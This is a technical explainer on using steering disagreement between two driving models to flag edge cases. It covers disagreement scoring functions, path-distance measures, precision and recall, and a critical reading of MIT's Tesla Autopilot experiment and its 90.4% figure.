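# Using Steering Disagreement Between Two Driving Models to Find Edge Cases

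## Driving models, steering angles and testing without a known right answer

Steering disagreement is a method for finding moments in road footage when automated driving software may be making a mistake. It runs two driving models on the same footage. Each model is a piece of software that takes camera images and outputs a steering command or a planned path. When their steering differs by a lot, the method flags that moment for a closer look.

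Given the same frame of a motorway lane splitting in two, one network might steer left into the branch while the other goes straight. If nobody has labelled the frame, there is no stored answer to compare with either output, and nothing in the picture shows where the driver wants to go. A program can still measure the difference between the two outputs, but it is much less clear how strongly that difference suggests a mistake, because either network could be right, or both.

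### Learning to steer by copying

Many driving models in this literature are end-to-end models, in which a single neural network turns sensor input into steering or a path, with no hand-written stages in between. The idea dates from 1989, when Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small network that steered a vehicle from road images. The modern reference point is NVIDIA's DAVE-2, later renamed PilotNet. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) recorded about 72 hours of human driving to train it. Cameras behind the windscreen filmed the road, and a connection to the car's internal data network (the CAN bus) logged the driver's steering.

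Each training example pairs one image with the steering command at that instant. The network, which has about 250,000 adjustable parameters, turns the image into a number, and training nudges the parameters so as to shrink the mean squared error

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(x_i)-s_i\right)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $f(x_i)$ the network's output for it and $s_i$ the recorded command. There is no separate lesson on what a lane or a kerb is. The usual name for this is imitation learning.

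Copying human drivers doesn't quite work, because they seldom drift towards the verge and so leave few examples of how to get back. The NVIDIA team made such examples by shifting and rotating images as if the car were out of position, and pairing each with a steering command that would bring it back within two seconds. They also removed every frame in which the driver was changing lanes or turning off, and over-represented bends. The network's targets therefore come partly from human driving and partly from its developers' decisions. Two networks whose developers made different decisions can steer differently on the same frame without either being faulty.

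The squared error can also teach a model to steer at the divider where a lane splits. Suppose half the recorded drivers curved left there and half curved right by the same amount, in images that look alike. The single output with the lowest average error is the mean of the two, which is straight ahead. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this averaging as a general weakness of training on one recorded answer per scene. Many newer planners output several candidate futures instead.

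### Steering angles and planned paths

"Steering angle" can mean the angle of the steering wheel or the angle of the road wheels, and the two differ by a large factor, roughly fifteen in an ordinary car. If the front wheels point at an angle $\delta$ and the distance between the axles is $L$, then, ignoring tyre slip, the car follows a circle of radius $r$ with

$$\frac{1}{r}=\frac{\tan\delta}{L}.$$

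For a car with 2.9 metres between the axles, turning the road wheels by one degree makes the car follow a circle with a radius of about 166 metres, while turning the steering wheel by one degree gives a radius of about 2.5 kilometres, which is close to a straight road. A disagreement of "one degree" therefore means little unless we know which angle it refers to. DAVE-2 avoided the problem by outputting $1/r$, the inverse of the turning radius, because this value doesn't depend on the car. The developers preferred $1/r$ to $r$ because the radius becomes infinite when the car drives straight.

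By 2020 NVIDIA had stopped using steering commands as PilotNet's output. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, explain that the same steering angle produces different paths depending on the car, the road surface and the road's sideways slope. The current steering angle also doesn't show where the car will go next, and it is hard to combine with a separate obstacle detector. NVIDIA trained the newer PilotNet on paths of 100 points spaced a metre apart, and a separate controller steered the car along the path the model produced.

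Research has since moved in the same direction, and Guan and colleagues call paths the dominant interface in end-to-end work. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines the difference formally. A direct control output is a triple $(\delta_t,\tau_t,\beta_t)$ of steering angle, throttle and brake at one time step. One common form of path is a pair of functions $(v(t),\kappa(t))$, which give speed and curvature over a stretch of future time. Curvature is again $1/r$, so a path contains steering, among other things. Some current benchmarks accept only paths, and *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) gets around this with a simulated vehicle that turns control commands into the path they would produce. Comparing the steering of a model that outputs controls with that of a model that outputs paths requires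 some such conversion.

### Why a road image has no answer key

In software testing, an "oracle" is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. Arithmetic is the oracle for a calculator, but it is hard to say what the oracle would be for a steering angle chosen from a road image.

Part of the trouble is that the image doesn't show the route. The 2020 PilotNet produced seven paths for every frame, including "lane stable", "split left" and "split right", and left the choice to a navigation system. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of difficult scenes from the driverless taxi company Waymo, supplies the route as an extra input by attaching one of three commands (straight, left or right) to each clip. The command specifies which branch to take at a fork, but not whether to change lanes, how much room to give a stopped van, or how fast to go.

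Even when the route is fixed, several paths may be good, and Waymo's labelling procedure shows how much work it takes to account for them properly. For one critical moment, software generates up to 64 candidate paths covering the next five seconds and narrows them to about a dozen or fewer. Trained raters choose three and score each out of ten, deducting two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A path that counts as safe and feasible scores at least six. This procedure is about as close to an oracle as the field has come. The scores are public for a validation set of 479 clips of 20 seconds each, less than three hours of driving in total.

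An easy substitute for a known right answer is to treat what the human driver did as correct. Guan and colleagues object that a recorded drive is one person's choice under one set of circumstances, and that a different path may have been as safe or safer. Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA ran into a practical version of this problem when they trained the path-based PilotNet on human drivers' paths, combined with artificially shifted images, and it drove poorly on real roads. They switched to the centre of the lane as marked by human labellers. Some of those labels were wrong too, and the team used disagreement to find them. They ran a trained network over new data and sent every large discrepancy between network and label to their most experienced people.

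### Differential testing

Compiler developers had faced the missing-oracle problem much earlier. A compiler translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Testers can generate millions of random programs, but nobody can work out by hand what each one should print. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) describes how he and his colleagues at Digital Equipment Corporation got around this. They compiled each random program with several C compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their output. If one version behaved differently from the rest, the compiler that produced it might have a bug.

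One of the bugs they found was in how a C compiler handled `if (1.1)`. In C, any number other than zero counts as true, so the statement that follows must run, but the compiler treated 1.1 as false and skipped it. A test program containing that line prints a message under one compiler and nothing under another, and a script can detect the difference by comparing the outputs, without any rules about C.

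McKeeman calls differential testing "part of the solution" to the oracle problem, because a person still had to examine each difference. The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so two compilers can produce different outputs that are both correct. The testers printed only a few significant digits to remove tiny rounding differences, which didn't interest them. Most of the bugs turned out to be in the compilers used only for comparison.

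In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to neural networks, including networks that steer. They reason that if one car turns left and others turn right on the same input, one of them is likely to be incorrect. That is plausible on an ordinary bend but much weaker at a fork. The analogy with compilers is loose in two other ways. Working compilers give identical results on nearly every test, whereas two steering networks will hardly ever output exactly the same number, so a tester has to decide how large a difference counts. The C standard also usually settles a dispute between compilers, but no document gives the correct steering angle for a frame, although road law rules out some outputs. Comparing driving models still reduces the need for labels, as it does with compilers.

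### Edge cases and corner cases

The differences in steering are supposed to lead to edge cases. An edge case is a rare or unusual driving situation in which a model is likely to fail. Whether a scene is an edge case depends on the model, since one model may fail in a scene that another handles easily.

Actual usage is looser. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025), a review of 110 studies, treats "corner case", "edge case" and "dangerous scenario" as related terms for the same thing in its literature search. Research groups also use different criteria for these terms. Xu and colleagues measure how rare the scenes are. Their automatic filters kept 0.1% of 6.4 million miles of driving, and human reviewers kept about a third of that, which gives a frequency of 0.03%. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding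 and colleagues, 2017), the MIT study that applied steering disagreement to Tesla's Autopilot, counts a moment as an edge case if it is likely to lead to a disengagement, when automated driving ends and the human takes over.

A third approach goes by the training data. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define a corner case as a new sensor reading $\tilde{x}$ with label $\tilde{y}$ for which

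$$P_{D}(\tilde{x},\tilde{y})\approx 0,$$

where $P_D$ is the distribution of the data the model trained on. The novelty may be local, such as an unknown object in an otherwise familiar street (they call this a semantic corner case), or it may affect the whole image, as fog does (a co-variate one). Their complaint about older catalogues of difficult scenes is that these reflect what people find odd. One such catalogue lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the cars from BMW and Daimler that may drive themselves without constant supervision do so only in traffic jams.

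The definition is cleaner than a catalogue, but it has two odd consequences. Taken literally, it gives almost every new photograph a probability of zero under a finite set of old ones, so what counts as a corner case depends on how one estimates closeness. Schmidt and colleagues use distances to training examples, or fitted Gaussian distributions, inside a network's internal representation. They also point out that a kind of weather stops being a corner case once developers train on it. This is true even if the model still handles that weather badly.

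So "rare", "outside the training data" and "this model fails here" are separate properties, and the history of DAVE-2 and its relatives has an example of each without at least one of the others:

- Snow covers New Jersey's roads for a small part of the year. The 2016 training recordings included snowy weather, though, and Bojarski and colleagues report that PilotNet did a credible job on a snow-covered road there in 2018. The scene was rare, and the model managed.
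- Sunshine in Las Vegas is not rare. NVIDIA tuned a demonstration car on a course there during an unusual wet spell before a trade show in January 2017, and when the sun came out the driving got worse. Retraining with recordings in other light, and with the course's new fences and banners, fixed it. Here the common condition was the one missing from the course data.
- Pei and colleagues show a network of the DAVE-2 type steering correctly to the left on one image, then to the right and into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy. The model fails, yet a slightly darker road is an everyday sight and hardly a new kind of scene.

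Steering disagreement does not directly measure any of these. It is most closely related to failure, because when only one course is safe, two models that steer very differently cannot both be following it. A person or another measure then has to establish whether the scene was also rare.

### Recorded footage, moving cars and the four steps

In an open-loop test, the model runs on recorded data, and its output does not affect later frames. If the model steers off the road, the next frame still shows the view from the original driver's position.

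In a closed-loop test, the model's steering moves a real or simulated car and so changes the model's next input. Bojarski and colleagues built a simulator in 2016 that did this with recorded video. It shifted each new frame to match where the network had steered, and reset the car whenever it strayed more than a metre from the lane centre.

A comparison of two models on stored footage is an open-loop test of both. In a moving car the position is mixed, because only one model's steering reaches the wheels and the other merely runs alongside. In either setting the method has the same four steps, here in the form that Fridman and colleagues gave it:

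1. Two driving models receive the same view of the road. The one under test is the primary system, and the one that runs only for comparison is the secondary system.
2. Each outputs a steering angle.
3. A program computes a disagreement score from the difference between the two angles, summed over a short window (one second in the MIT study).
4. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold, the program flags the moment for a human. A lower threshold sends more moments to that person, many of them harmless, and a higher one lets more of the primary system's mistakes go by unflagged.

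## How two steering outputs become a disagreement score

The gap between two steering outputs changes from frame to frame, and a flagging rule needs one number per moment. Fridman and colleagues mention sophisticated ways to get that number, such as modelling the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of the disagreement, but deliberately chose a simple sum.

### The MIT function

Let $a_t$ be the steering angle from the primary system at frame $t$ and $b_t$ the angle from the secondary system, both in degrees. The function first clips each angle, so that anything beyond 10 degrees in either direction counts as 10. It then divides by 10, which puts every value between −1 and 1:

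$$\tilde a_t=\frac{\max(-10,\min(10,a_t))}{10},$$

and likewise for $\tilde b_t$. Next it takes the difference in each frame and adds up the differences over 30 frames, which is one second of video:

$$S_t=\sum_{i=0}^{29}\left|\tilde a_{t-i}-\tilde b_{t-i}\right|.$$

A moment counts as a likely edge case if $S_t$ reaches a threshold $\delta$. Fridman and colleagues chose $\delta=10$ because it gave the lowest average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate on their test data. The largest possible score is 60, which occurs when the two systems steer hard in opposite directions for the whole second. A score of 10 corresponds to an average gap of three and a third degrees.

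Some worked cases, assuming that the two outputs are equal for the rest of the second:

| Primary system | Secondary system | Duration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.33° | 30 frames (1 s) | 30 × 0.333 = 10 |
| 0° | 10° | 10 frames (0.33 s) | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| −10° | 10° | 5 frames (0.17 s) | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| 8° | 40° | 30 frames (1 s) | 30 × 0.2 = 6 |
| 12° | 40° | 30 frames (1 s) | 30 × 0 = 0 |

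The first three cases reach the threshold, so the function treats a small, lasting gap the same as a large, brief one. The last two do not reach it, although the outputs are 32 and 28 degrees apart before clipping. In the 28-degree case, clipping turns outputs of 12 and 40 degrees into the same number.

How much this matters depends on which angle the function uses, which appears to be that of the steering wheel. The MIT demonstration car took the angle from the CAN bus, and in Fridman and colleagues' video of the drive, the line on the screen follows the wheel as the driver moves it. In the earlier example car, with 2.9 metres between its axles, turning the steering wheel ten degrees makes the car follow a bend with a radius of about 250 metres. Most motorway driving stays within ten degrees. On a slip road or a roundabout, both outputs may be well past ten degrees, and then one model can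 steer much more sharply than the other without raising the score.

Clipping has some advantages. A bad frame can add at most 2 to the sum, so it never triggers a flag on its own. The secondary network also learned from frames that the researchers had balanced over the same range of −10 to 10 degrees, so there is less reason to trust its exact output outside that range.

### Absolute or signed differences

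The absolute value in the formula for $S_t$ is an interpretation. Fridman and colleagues write only that they compute "the difference" and sum it, and their 2019 workshop version uses the same words. If the secondary network steers 5 degrees to the left of Autopilot for half a second and then 5 degrees to the right for another half second, the signed differences cancel to zero, but the absolute differences add up to 15 and the function flags the moment.

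A plain signed sum would also flag only the cases where one particular system steers further left than the other, which can't be what the researchers intended. In the video they use the phrase "disagreement magnitude", which weakly suggests that they dropped the sign. They may have dropped it in each frame or only after summing the differences over the second, and these methods give different scores whenever the gap changes direction within that second.

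There is a decent argument for dropping it only at the end. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested several ways of scoring a model's steering against an expert driver's. They reason that random errors make a car wobble slightly around its path, while a lasting bias to one side leads to a crash. One of their measures therefore keeps the sign while adding up, and weights each frame by the speed $v$. With a second model in place of the expert, it becomes

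$$C_t=\left|\sum_{i=0}^{T}(a_{t+i}-b_{t+i})\,v_{t+i}\right|.$$

This method ignores wobble, which is fine for finding moments when a car would leave its lane. It is a poor choice if wobbling is itself the fault, or if a model swerves and then corrects. Every case in the table has a gap in one direction only, so the scores are the same whichever version the MIT group used. But a threshold of 10 is only known to suit the version the group tuned it on, so anyone repeating the experiment should check both.

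### Lining up the two signals in time

Two models can agree perfectly and still produce a high score if one signal arrives late. If the steering wheel turns at a rate $\omega$ and one signal lags the other by $\tau$, the apparent gap is

$$|a_t-b_t|\approx\omega\tau.$$

When the wheel is turning at 20 degrees per second, a lag of 0.2 seconds creates a false gap of 4 degrees. If this happens as the wheel swings from 10 degrees on one side to 10 degrees on the other, in the middle of a longer turn, the score for that second is about 10.6, which is enough for a flag. The score would be 12 if clipping didn't remove part of the gap at the start. These false gaps appear mostly at the beginning and end of bends, where a real disagreement would also be most interesting.

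The MIT demonstration car took less than 200 milliseconds to go from a camera image to an updated screen, so the network's output lagged the image by less than that. The Autopilot signal was also delayed, because the CAN bus carries the wheel's current angle, and the wheel moves only after Autopilot has processed its own image and the steering motor has responded. The network was trained to match recorded wheel angles, so it may have learned some of that delay, if each image was paired with the angle recorded at the same instant. Fridman and colleagues don't report the remaining lag between the two signals.

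A correction taken from one car may not suit another. comma.ai, which develops the open-source driver assistance software openpilot, reported in its 2025 release notes, *openpilot 0.9.9*, that steering delay varies even between cars of the same model. This delay includes processing time, the steering motor's delay and the car's own response. The company added a program to estimate each car's delay while it drives. The program at first ran without affecting the steering, but the company began using the learned values on the road with the next release, *openpilot 0.10*.

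For recorded data the remedy is fairly simple. The first step is to put both signals on a common clock. comma.ai does this in its public dataset *comma steering control* by interpolating every signal to the same instant. The second step is to estimate the remaining lag from a long stretch of ordinary driving, by finding the shift that makes the signals match best:

$$\hat\tau=\arg\min_{\tau}\sum_t\left(a_t-b_{t+\tau}\right)^2.$$

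This shift should stay fixed afterwards. If the program picks a new best shift for every second, it will also remove real disagreements in which one model reacts to a bend too late.

Frame rate also needs care because openpilot's driving model runs 20 times a second, so 30 of its outputs cover one and a half seconds rather than one. Using the mean gap instead of the sum avoids this problem.

### Other scores from the same angles

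Write $d_t=a_t-b_t$ for the gap in frame $t$, without clipping, and $N$ for the number of frames in the window. The two obvious alternatives to a sum are the peak difference and the root mean square:

$$P=\max_t|d_t|,\qquad R=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_t d_t^2}.$$

In the table's first case, a steady gap of 3.33 degrees for a second has a peak and root mean square of 3.33. In the second, a gap of 10 degrees for a third of a second has the same mean, but its peak is 10 and its root mean square is 5.8. Both measures therefore rank the brief, large gap higher. The peak is useful for catching a sudden jerk of the wheel, but a single corrupted frame can also make it high. The root mean square is a compromise that still gives large gaps extra weight but is less sensitive to a single frame.

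Other scores compare only the general direction of the two outputs. Codevilla and colleagues sort each angle into left, straight or right, using a cut-off $\sigma$, and count the frames in which the categories differ. They also count frames in which the gap is at least a fixed fraction of the reference angle, $|d_t|\ge\alpha|a_t|$, reasoning that small differences matter less in a sharp turn. Small noise doesn't affect the category count unless an angle is near the cut-off, where a difference of a tenth of a degree can change its category. The relative count is very sensitive on straight roads, because $a_t$ is close to zero and almost any gap reaches the limit.

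A gap of two degrees may be routine on a winding lane and very unusual on an empty motorway. One way to allow for this is to scale the gap by its usual size on similar roads:

$$z_t=\frac{|d_t|-m_c}{s_c},$$

where $m_c$ is the average gap on roads of type $c$ and $s_c$ is its standard deviation. If the average on straight motorway is 0.4 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.2, a gap of 1.4 degrees scores 5. If the winding lane has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, even a gap of 6 degrees scores only 1. The weakness is that a model which always steers badly on winding lanes raises the average there, and so makes its own failures look normal.

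None of these scores takes speed into account, except for the weighted sum $C_t$. The same gap at the wheel has a much larger effect on a fast car. Converting the angles to curvature, $\kappa=1/r$, makes different cars comparable, and multiplying by the speed squared gives the difference in lateral acceleration:

$$\Delta a_{\text{lat}}=v^2\,|\kappa_a-\kappa_b|.$$

For the car with a 2.9-metre wheelbase, the MIT threshold of 3.33 degrees corresponds to a difference in lateral acceleration of about 0.13 m/s² at 36 km/h, which a passenger would barely notice, and 1.2 m/s² at 108 km/h. A score based on lateral acceleration is therefore easier to relate to what the car would do, but it gives less weight to disagreements at low speed, where a car can still hit a cyclist.

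With more than two models, a natural score is the variance of their outputs,

$$u_t=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(f_k(x_t)-\bar f(x_t)\right)^2,$$

where $f_k(x_t)$ is the output of model $k$ for frame $x_t$ and $\bar f(x_t)$ is the average over all $K$ models. For two models this is just $d_t^2/4$, so it contains nothing new. A third model adds information, but the variance doesn't make good use of it. Outputs of 0, 0 and 6 degrees have a variance of 8, and outputs of 0, 3 and 6 have a variance of 6. In the first case two models agree against a third, in the second all three differ, and the scores are nearly the same. Looking at the individual outputs is more informative.

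Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 models and measured how well each error score predicted the share of trips a model completed in a simulator. For the better half of the models, tested in a town and weather absent from training, the correlation with success (ignoring the sign) was 0.39 for the mean squared error, 0.61 for the mean absolute error, 0.64 for the relative count and 0.65 for the left-straight-right count. To their surprise, neither weighting by speed nor accumulating the signed error over time improved on the plain absolute error.

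This ranking didn't hold up well on harder routes. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared 82 models using a driving score that also penalises collisions and traffic violations. The correlations of the category count and the relative count with this score fell to 0.22 and 0.56. They then gave more weight to errors in frames where the same network's outputs varied widely across repeated runs with some of its units randomly switched off, which gave a correlation of 0.69. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they used separately trained networks instead of repeated runs.

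These findings give some support for treating variance as a sign of difficult moments. However, both studies measured errors against an expert's driving and used them to rank whole models. A disagreement score is calculated without an expert reference and is used to find single moments, so the best formula for ranking models may not be the best one for finding those moments.

### Distances between planned paths

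Models that output paths need a different comparison. Suppose each model gives $K$ points for the same future times, $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and $q_1,\dots,q_K$. The most common measure is the average displacement,

$$D=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert p_k-q_k\rVert,$$

and a variant uses only the distance between the last points. Both include differences in speed. Imagine two models that plan to drive straight along the same lane, one at 25 metres per second and the other at 23.5. With a point every half second for three seconds, the average displacement is 2.6 metres, although the steering is identical.

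*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared the paths of VAD, an end-to-end planner, with those of human drivers in a public dataset. Three seconds ahead, the planner was more than a metre too far forward or back in 79.2% of assessable frames, and more than a metre off to the side in 31.5%. A rule that uses average displacement will therefore flag many disagreements about speed.

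To isolate steering, one can measure the sideways offset at the end of the path,

$$E=\left|(p_K-q_K)\cdot n\right|,$$

where $n$ is a direction at right angles to a reference path. Advani and colleagues use the human driver's path as the reference. With two models and no human path, one of the models has to provide it, and on a tight bend the result depends on which one. They also compare headings, by taking the direction of travel over the last second of each path and measuring the angle between the two. Heading can reveal that two paths are about to separate while they are still close together. The limits they chose for a failure were 2 metres of average displacement, 1 metre of sideways offset and 10 degrees of heading.

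Two paths are comparable only if they are for the same route and start from the same position. If a planner outputs separate paths for going straight and turning off, a program must first select the paths for the same route. The starting positions can also differ. Before version 0.10, openpilot's model predicted the path a human would be driving in the scene, which might not start at the car's position. The newer model plans a path from the car's position back to the lane centre. If the car is off-centre, the two versions will output different paths even if they detect the lane in the same place.

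The size and duration of a disagreement can be measured separately, whether the outputs are compared as paths or angles. *A Differential Testing Framework to Identify Critical AV Failures Leveraging Arbitrary Inputs* (2025) assesses how severe a difference is, then checks whether it persists.

### Measuring how well a flagging rule works

Once there is a score and a threshold, one can count how often the rule is right. This requires some independent definition of a failure. Fridman and colleagues used disengagements, for example. Suppose a rule has examined 1,000 one-second windows, of which 100 were failures:

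| | Failure | No failure |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary windows that the rule flags, 90 out of 900, or 10%.
- The miss rate is the share of failures it doesn't flag, 10 out of 100, also 10%.
- Recall is the share of failures it does flag, 90%. It is always one minus the miss rate.
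- Precision is the share of flagged windows that are failures, 90 out of 180, or 50%.

Lowering the threshold increases both recall and the false alarm rate. The ROC curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it, usually written AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary window. AUROC is 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect one.

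Recall involves only the failures and the false alarm rate involves only the ordinary windows. If we add ten times as many ordinary windows of the same kind, neither rate changes, so the ROC curve stays where it is. Precision mixes the two groups. If $\pi$ is the share of windows that are failures, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

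With $r=0.9$ and $f=0.1$ as in the table, precision is 90% when half the windows are failures and 50% when a tenth are. When one window in a thousand is a failure, precision is 0.9%, so a reviewer would look at more than a hundred flagged clips to find one failure. Fridman and colleagues drew equal numbers of test windows from disengagement periods and other driving, so we can't infer from their average error rate of 9.6% at the threshold of 10 what share of flags would be useful on an ordinary drive.

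The same group's experiment on photographs shows this effect. They ran two image classifiers on a standard set of 50,000 pictures and flagged the 23.3% on which the classifiers' first guesses differed. If a failure means that the primary classifier's first guess is wrong, which happens for 25.2% of pictures, the flags have a precision of 62.4%. If it means that the right answer isn't among that classifier's first five guesses, which happens for 8.0%, precision falls to 22.2% for the same flagged pictures. Most of the drop occurs because failures are rarer under the second definition. Putting 8.0% into the formula, while keeping the recall and false alarm rate from the first definition, already lowers precision to 30%. The rest occurs because recall and the false alarm rate also change under the second definition.

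Advani and colleagues made a similar comparison with software that draws lane maps from camera images. They kept the warning scores fixed and made the definition of a failure stricter, which lowered the share of failures from 80.4% to 13.8%. The area under the ROC curve for their main monitor stayed between 0.70 and 0.78. They also report average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, and compare it with the share of failures, which is roughly the average precision of random flagging.

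A high AUROC can be misleading if the score mainly separates one kind of road from another. For VAD, large heading errors were rare on straight roads and common in turns. Advani and colleagues found that the navigation command alone predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.795. More elaborate monitors exceeded 0.9 over all the data, but all of them were close to chance on strongly curved paths. Steering disagreement may well have the same problem, since two models have more room to differ in a bend than on a straight road. AUROC is therefore worth calculating separately for straight and curved roads before concluding that a score finds failures.

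## The MIT experiment with Tesla Autopilot and a second network

The threshold of 10 comes from an MIT experiment in which researchers paired Tesla's Autopilot with their own steering network. Fridman and colleagues first published the experiment in 2017, revised the paper in 2018 and presented a workshop version in 2019. They tested whether the gap between the two steering angles could predict a disengagement. Their main result is 90.4%, but how to interpret it depends on what it is a percentage of.

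### The two systems and the recordings

The primary system was the first generation of Autopilot, in which software from the supplier Mobileye interpreted the view from a single camera. The researchers had only Autopilot's steering angle, with no access to its code or to any measure of its confidence. The method is appealing partly because the same arrangement should work for any car whose steering and forward view researchers can record.

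The recordings came from a naturalistic driving study, in which people make their ordinary trips in cars fitted with cameras and data loggers. The project combines high-definition video with data from the car and information about the driver (Fridman, 2017, *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study*). The steering experiment used 420 hours from 16 Teslas, all with Autopilot controlling both steering and speed. At 30 frames a second that is about 45 million frames.

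The secondary system was an end-to-end network modelled on NVIDIA's DAVE-2. It had five convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns in the image, and four further layers that reduced their output to 100 numbers, then 50, then 10 and finally one, the steering angle. Like DAVE-2, it was trained by minimising the mean squared error, but it learned to copy Autopilot instead of human drivers. Fridman and colleagues reasoned that a car on Autopilot leaves its lane only during an automated lane change or a disengagement. They had a complete list of both, so they could treat the rest of the recordings as correct lane keeping without paying anyone to label them.

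Most of this driving was nearly straight, and a network trained on all of it would learn to output steering angles close to zero. The researchers therefore sorted the frames into one-degree bins from −10 to 10 degrees and took no more frames from any bin than the smallest bin held. That left about 100,000 frames for training and 50,000 for validation, a third of one per cent of the footage. If all 20 bins contributed equally, each supplied about 7,500 frames, or four minutes of video. Frames a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, so the network may have learned sharper bends from few places.

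### Five ways to present the video

The network's input was a 256 by 144 pixel image with three channels, which in an ordinary picture hold red, green and blue. The group tried five ways of filling the channels, listed here from largest to smallest average steering error. $F_t$ is the frame at time $t$, with time counted in frames.

| Name | The three channels | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| M5 | Red, green and blue of the current frame | One frame |
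| M4 | Edges found in each of those colours | One frame |
| M3 | Grey versions of $F_t$, $F_{t-10}$ and $F_{t-20}$ | 0.67 s |
| M2 | $F_t-F_{t-10}$, $F_t-F_{t-5}$, $F_t-F_{t-1}$ | 0.33 s |
| M1 | $F_{t-20}-F_{t-30}$, $F_{t-10}-F_{t-20}$, $F_t-F_{t-10}$ | 1 s |

Subtracting one frame from another removes whatever stays the same, such as the overall brightness, and leaves what has moved. Fridman and colleagues say this is why differences help, since lane markings are among the things that move. M2 did better than M3 although it covers half as much time, which suggests that subtraction itself helps. M1's further advantage is harder to explain because M1 also has the longest history, and no plain-frame version covered a full second.

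M1 may have succeeded because it contains information about Autopilot's recent steering. When a car turns, the whole view shifts sideways, and the difference between two frames contains that shift. M1 therefore includes information about how the car has been turning over the past second, and Autopilot was steering during these recordings. A network could achieve a low average error by estimating Autopilot's recent steering from the image motion and predicting that it will continue. If Autopilot then drifted towards a barrier, the network's predictions would tend to follow, at least at first. The average error doesn't show whether a network is doing this or reading the road well. The error on frames where the steering had just changed abruptly would be a better check.

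The group used M1 for everything that followed.

### How the group scored its predictions

The recordings included 6,500 disengagements, some initiated by the driver and some by Autopilot. The group marked the period from five seconds before each disengagement to one second after it. It then drew equal numbers of one-second windows from these periods and from the rest of the driving, and computed the disagreement score for each window.

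With the threshold at 10, the average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate was 0.096. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the score separates the two kinds of window very well on this sample. The group chose the threshold on the same data, which makes the figure look better than it would on new data, but probably only slightly, because they adjusted just one number and had thousands of disengagements.

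A bigger limitation is that all windows in a period count equally. The average error is the same whether a flag comes five seconds before a disengagement, which gives a driver time to look up and take the wheel, or half a second before, which gives almost none. Fridman and colleagues don't report how early the flags came.

### Two meanings of 90.4%

The 90.4% figure is one minus 0.096. In the body of the paper, Fridman and colleagues describe it as the accuracy with which the score predicts, from any one second of Autopilot driving in the test data, whether a disengagement will happen in the next five seconds. In the abstract of the later versions, however, they write that the method predicts 90.4% of the disengagements that people had labelled as challenging.

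The abstract's claim is about recall, which depends only on the miss rate. An average error of 9.6% could mean a miss rate of 9.6%, and so a recall of 90.4%. It could also mean a miss rate of 4% and a false alarm rate of 15.2%, for a recall of 96%, or rates of 15% and 4.2%, for a recall of 85%. The claim also requires a set of labelled disengagements, but the researchers describe no labelling procedure and treat all 6,500 disengagements as cases that a human handled better. The 2017 version already contained both the 0.096 error and the 90.4% figure, with no mention of human labels.

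The reported method supports the claim about accuracy if "accuracy" means one minus the average of the two error rates in a sample with equal numbers of both kinds of window. It doesn't support the claim about challenging disengagements. Even the wording in the body slightly overstates the result, because "any one second of Autopilot driving" suggests that the two kinds of window appeared in their ordinary proportions, and some of the windows came from after the disengagement.

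This matters because a later MIT study suggests that many disengagements are not challenging. For *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), annotators reviewed 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found 8,729 "tricky situations". If each disengagement contained at most one, 46% were tricky. At the same rate, about 3,000 of the 6,500 would be tricky.

### How many flags would be correct

On an ordinary drive, disengagements are much rarer than in the test sample. The paper's own totals allow an estimate of how rare. If all the six-second periods lie within the 420 hours and don't overlap, they fill

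$$\pi=\frac{6{,}500\times 6}{420\times 3{,}600}\approx 0.026$$

of the time, or 2.6%. Suppose that the false alarm rate and the miss rate are both 9.6%. The precision formula then gives

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.026\times 0.904}{0.026\times 0.904+0.974\times 0.096}\approx 0.20.$$

About one flag in five would be correct. For an average hour of Autopilot driving, cut into 3,600 windows of one second, the counts look like this:

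| | Near a disengagement | Other driving |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 84 | 337 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 3,170 |

A rule that never flagged anything would classify 97.4% of these windows correctly, compared with 90.4% for the disagreement score. Such a rule would be useless, so the comparison reflects a flaw in accuracy as a measure, but it also means we can learn little about ordinary driving from the headline figure.

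The one-in-five result depends on several assumptions. If the two error rates are unequal but still average 9.6%, precision is 31% with a false alarm rate of 5% and 14% with a false alarm rate of 15%. The final second of each period comes after Autopilot has stopped steering, so it arguably lies outside the 420 hours. Leaving it out lowers the share of time to 2.1% and the precision to 17%. The calculation also assumes that the ordinary windows in the test were typical of ordinary driving.

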